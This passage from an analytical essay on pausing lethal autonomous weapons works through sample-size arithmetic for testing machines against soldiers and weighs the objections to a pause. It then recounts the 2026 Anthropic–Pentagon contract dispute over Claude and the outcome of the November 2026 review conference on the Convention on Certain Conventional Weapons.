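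### An exit test with numbers

Arkin's condition for ending a pause needs a definition of success. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack in 2% of their encounters with people or objects they should leave alone, and developers claim that a machine does so in 1%. The number of encounters needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is the soldiers' rate and *p*₂ is the machine's. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, which limits how often testers would find a difference if there were none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, the chance that they detect the difference if it is real. The term in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001, so *n* is about 2,300.

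In a typical test of this size, the soldiers would make 46 wrongful attacks and the machine 23. The testers still could not claim to have shown that the machine halves the error rate, because the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. With only 300 encounters per group, they would detect the improvement about one time in six, so a weapon that really was safer would usually fail the test.

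At five minutes each, 2,300 encounters take about 190 hours, so an army could run this test in months. Studying rarer errors takes many more encounters. When the machine's error rate is half the soldiers' and both are small, the formula simplifies to about 47/*p*₁. If soldiers make one wrongful attack in 10,000 encounters, each group needs about 470,000 encounters. This comparison needs even more trials than the 3/*n* bound, which applies to a machine tested alone.

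Soldiers' errors are also correlated within crews, because some crews are quicker to fire than others. If each crew handles 50 encounters and that correlation is 0.05, the human group needs 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, times as many encounters as it would if errors were independent. The total is about 8,000 encounters from 160 crews, a serious demand on an army that also has to train and deploy those crews.

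#### Hard cases and missed threats

Testers could save time by using only difficult encounters, where errors are more common, but the result could be badly misleading. Suppose one encounter in 100 is hard. Soldiers wrongly attack in 2% of hard encounters and 1 in 100,000 easy ones, while the machine wrongly attacks in 1% of hard encounters and 20 in 100,000 easy ones. The machine would do better in a test that used only hard encounters. Over a million encounters, however, it would make about 298 wrongful attacks (100 in hard encounters and 198 in easy ones), compared with about 210 by soldiers (200 in hard encounters and 10 in easy ones).

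The machine halves the error rate in the cases that testers thought most important but still causes about 40% more wrongful attacks. This is plausible because a classifier can mistake an ordinary bus for a tank when no soldier would. A fair exit test therefore also needs a large sample of easy encounters.

The research also has to count the threats that get through. Suppose soldiers and the machine both stop 90% of real threats, and states would accept a machine that stopped up to five percentage points fewer than soldiers do. Showing that the machine meets that standard would take about 450 encounters with real threats for the soldiers and another 450 for the machine, at 80% power and a one-sided 5% significance level. How large a shortfall to accept is a political decision, because it weighs civilians' lives against soldiers' lives.

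#### Who supplies the human baseline

The result of comparing a machine with soldiers can depend more on which soldiers are chosen than on the machine. If poorly trained crews wrongly attack in 4% of encounters and experts in 1%, a machine that does so in 2% has half the error rate of the poorly trained crews but twice that of the experts. An army that wants the weapon and the company that makes it have a reason to choose poorly trained crews, while opponents have a reason to choose experts.

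Using records from past wars would avoid the need to stage a trial, but these records usually list known mistakes and omit the number of encounters in which soldiers correctly held fire. Arkin cites a survey of American troops in Iraq as evidence of poor respect for civilians, but the rate in the formula cannot be calculated from attitudes and reports of misconduct.

An independent institute could run the comparison, with crews chosen at random from units that would otherwise do the job. It should set the scenarios and the pass mark before anyone sees the machine's results. Armies would have to give it access to secret equipment and procedures, which they would probably resist. Several allied armies could supply crews for the same test, though they might all want the weapon to pass.

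The comparison should also include soldiers who have the machine's advice. Suppose soldiers alone make wrongful attacks in 2% of encounters, the machine alone in 1%, and soldiers with the machine's advice in 0.7%. The autonomous weapon passes Arkin's test, but it would still make more wrongful attacks than soldiers who have its advice. On these figures, the best use of the technology would be to advise soldiers, at least where a person has time to decide.

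### Objections to a pause

#### Unclear definitions

An article in IEEE Spectrum concludes from the mixed history of arms control that states cannot comply with a limit if they disagree about where it lies. It cites the disputed line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. That line is hard to draw in practice because a drone that follows a truck chosen by its pilot may use almost the same software as one that chooses the truck itself.

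Supporters can reply that a pause need not cover every use of AI. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that limits may work in specific cases. The ban Russell proposes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, would exclude remotely piloted drones. It would also exclude antimissile defences, because their targets are not human. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes separate rules for weapons that use modern AI, which would exclude many older automatic systems.

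Narrow definitions of autonomy make agreement easier, but they can exclude dangerous weapons such as Patriot, an antimissile defence that killed three airmen, or landmines, which follow simple rules but are indiscriminate. States would probably do better to agree on a list of specific weapons and update it than to wait for a perfect definition.

#### Compliance that nobody can verify

Autonomy is harder to verify than a missile count because it can be a software setting. The roadmap's distinction between people and vehicles would be especially hard to check, since an army could load a different target profile into the same drone overnight.

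States could require weapons to keep protected records of each target selection, and let inspectors examine some of the records after an incident. This would help with larger weapons that return to base, but much less with a cheap drone that destroys itself. Verification matters less for the national moratoria that Heyns proposed, because each state would halt its own programme without waiting for proof that others had done so, though this would leave it exposed if its rivals carried on.

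#### Rivals who continue

Wallach raised this objection to his own proposal. He expected that some country would deploy crude autonomous weapons and that American manufacturers would use that as a reason to build better ones. Countries whose drones face heavy jamming have an even stronger motive to build them.

A pause on deployment that allows research would reduce the risk, because a state could keep developing countermeasures and would not have to start from nothing if the pause collapsed. States could also exempt defences against incoming missiles and drones, or let the pause lapse if a major power broke it. A country that needs the weapons now, such as one being invaded, would still be at a disadvantage and would find a pause much harder to support than other countries would.

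#### Lives lost by delay

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* notes the view that autonomous weapons would commit fewer atrocities than people, and that developing them might be a moral imperative. If that view is right, each year of delay leads to more deaths. But deploying a bad weapon also leads to deaths, and a simple calculation can compare the two risks.

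Suppose again that soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians a year. A new weapon will either halve that number or double it, and *q* is the probability that it halves it. If the army uses the weapon at once for ten years, the expected number of lives saved is

500*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*).

A two-year pause with a dependable test would keep a bad weapon out of service but delay a good one. If *q* is the probability that the weapon is good, the pause would save 400*q* lives on average. That is more than immediate deployment would save unless *q* is above about 91%.

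That result assumes that the army keeps using a bad weapon for the full ten years. If it noticed the problem and withdrew the weapon after one year, the expected saving from immediate use would be 500*q* − 100(1 − *q*), and the pause would be better only if *q* were below 50%. The case for a pause is therefore much stronger when armies are slow to find and admit their mistakes, and the American record on this in 2026 is not encouraging.

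The calculation also depends on a reliable test and a pause that ends on time. If states kept renewing the pause after a weapon had passed the test, the pause would cause the harm its critics fear.

#### Killing that no research result could justify

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Wallach considers machines that pick targets and start attacks *mala in se* (evil in themselves), as he does biological weapons. He argues that machines lack empathy and cannot take responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) calls for a permanent ban before such weapons spread.

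Human Rights Watch (2020) adds that it would be legally difficult, and arguably unfair, to hold an operator responsible for a robot's unforeseeable actions. It also cites the Martens Clause, a provision in several treaties under which, when no specific law applies, civilians are still protected by "the principles of humanity and dictates of public conscience". It argues that a machine that kills violates human dignity because it cannot understand the value of the life it takes.

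Arkin, by contrast, would count a reduction in civilian deaths as a humanitarian gain. If a missile destroys a family's house, they may well care more about whether the attack could have been avoided than about who chose the target. But the law already prohibits some weapons regardless of their military advantages, so it is not strange to think that some ways of killing are wrong even when they cause fewer deaths.

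Research can answer part of the objection, because more predictable weapons would let a commander foresee more of what they would do, making it fairer to hold her responsible. But reducing errors can't settle whether a machine's choice to kill violates dignity. People who believe that it does should argue for a ban, since a pause that ends when the weapons become safe enough would then permit what they oppose. They would also have to accept that some civilians could die because of the ban if the machines proved safer.

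### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In February 2026 this argument became part of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model Claude and wanted permission for any lawful use. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

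Anthropic's position is close to Arkin's, except that Anthropic was a supplier imposing the pause on its own product. It has the same gap, because Amodei gave no error rate at which Anthropic would change its mind. The offer of joint research could have filled that gap if the two sides had first agreed on a test. To find out whether Claude could control a weapon, an army would need trials like those above, which Anthropic could not run realistically without military crews and data.

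Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a company should not dictate how the military used a lawful product. A serious argument for the latter claim is that voters can remove a government but have no say in a company's terms of use. But the Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "any lawful use" could have included them later. The officials' assurance described their intentions at the time and would not have bound their successors.

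On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. American forces were still using Claude inside Maven when the attack on Iran began on 28 February. Anthropic's restriction did not prevent this use, because people were still approving the targets.

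OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, OpenAI's national security chief argued that the deal was sound because it limited the company's models to the cloud (remote data centres), and autonomous weapons need to run their software on board. This limit does restrict the models' use in a drone that has lost its link, but it is less effective for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the weapon the coordinates.

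In the same article, Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, warned of "a race to the bottom" if one company is willing to cross ethical lines that others respect. If one supplier refuses, it can delay the military only until another offers something similar. The refusal may still have some value if it leads Congress or the Pentagon to set a testing standard for every supplier.

### The November 2026 review conference

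States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution could not force the convention's members to negotiate, because they decide by consensus.

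American and Russian opposition was clear before the review conference opened in Geneva. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported resistance from both countries at preparatory talks in September. On 16 November, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that both looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules, which Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting.

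That proposal failed. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections also forced diplomats to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November.

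The conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. A diplomat quoted in Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* took a similar view but complained that the military powers had put up many obstacles.

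Campaigners were much less satisfied. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking while the weapons enabled atrocities. The new mandate requires the experts to produce a text, which goes beyond another round of general discussion. But states accepted no pause, so they can keep developing and using the weapons while the experts work.

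The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would go further than the 2019 roadmap, which would let a similar halt expire after five years. To ban unpredictable weapons, states would have to decide how to measure predictability, so the experts would need some of the same test methods that a pause was meant to produce.

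Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the current UN framework, Cyprus Mail reports. States used such a process to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, although the United States and Russia never joined the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly bind its members without American or Russian consent, and might make the weapons harder to sell or publicly defend. It would do much less to protect civilians in wars fought by countries that stayed out.
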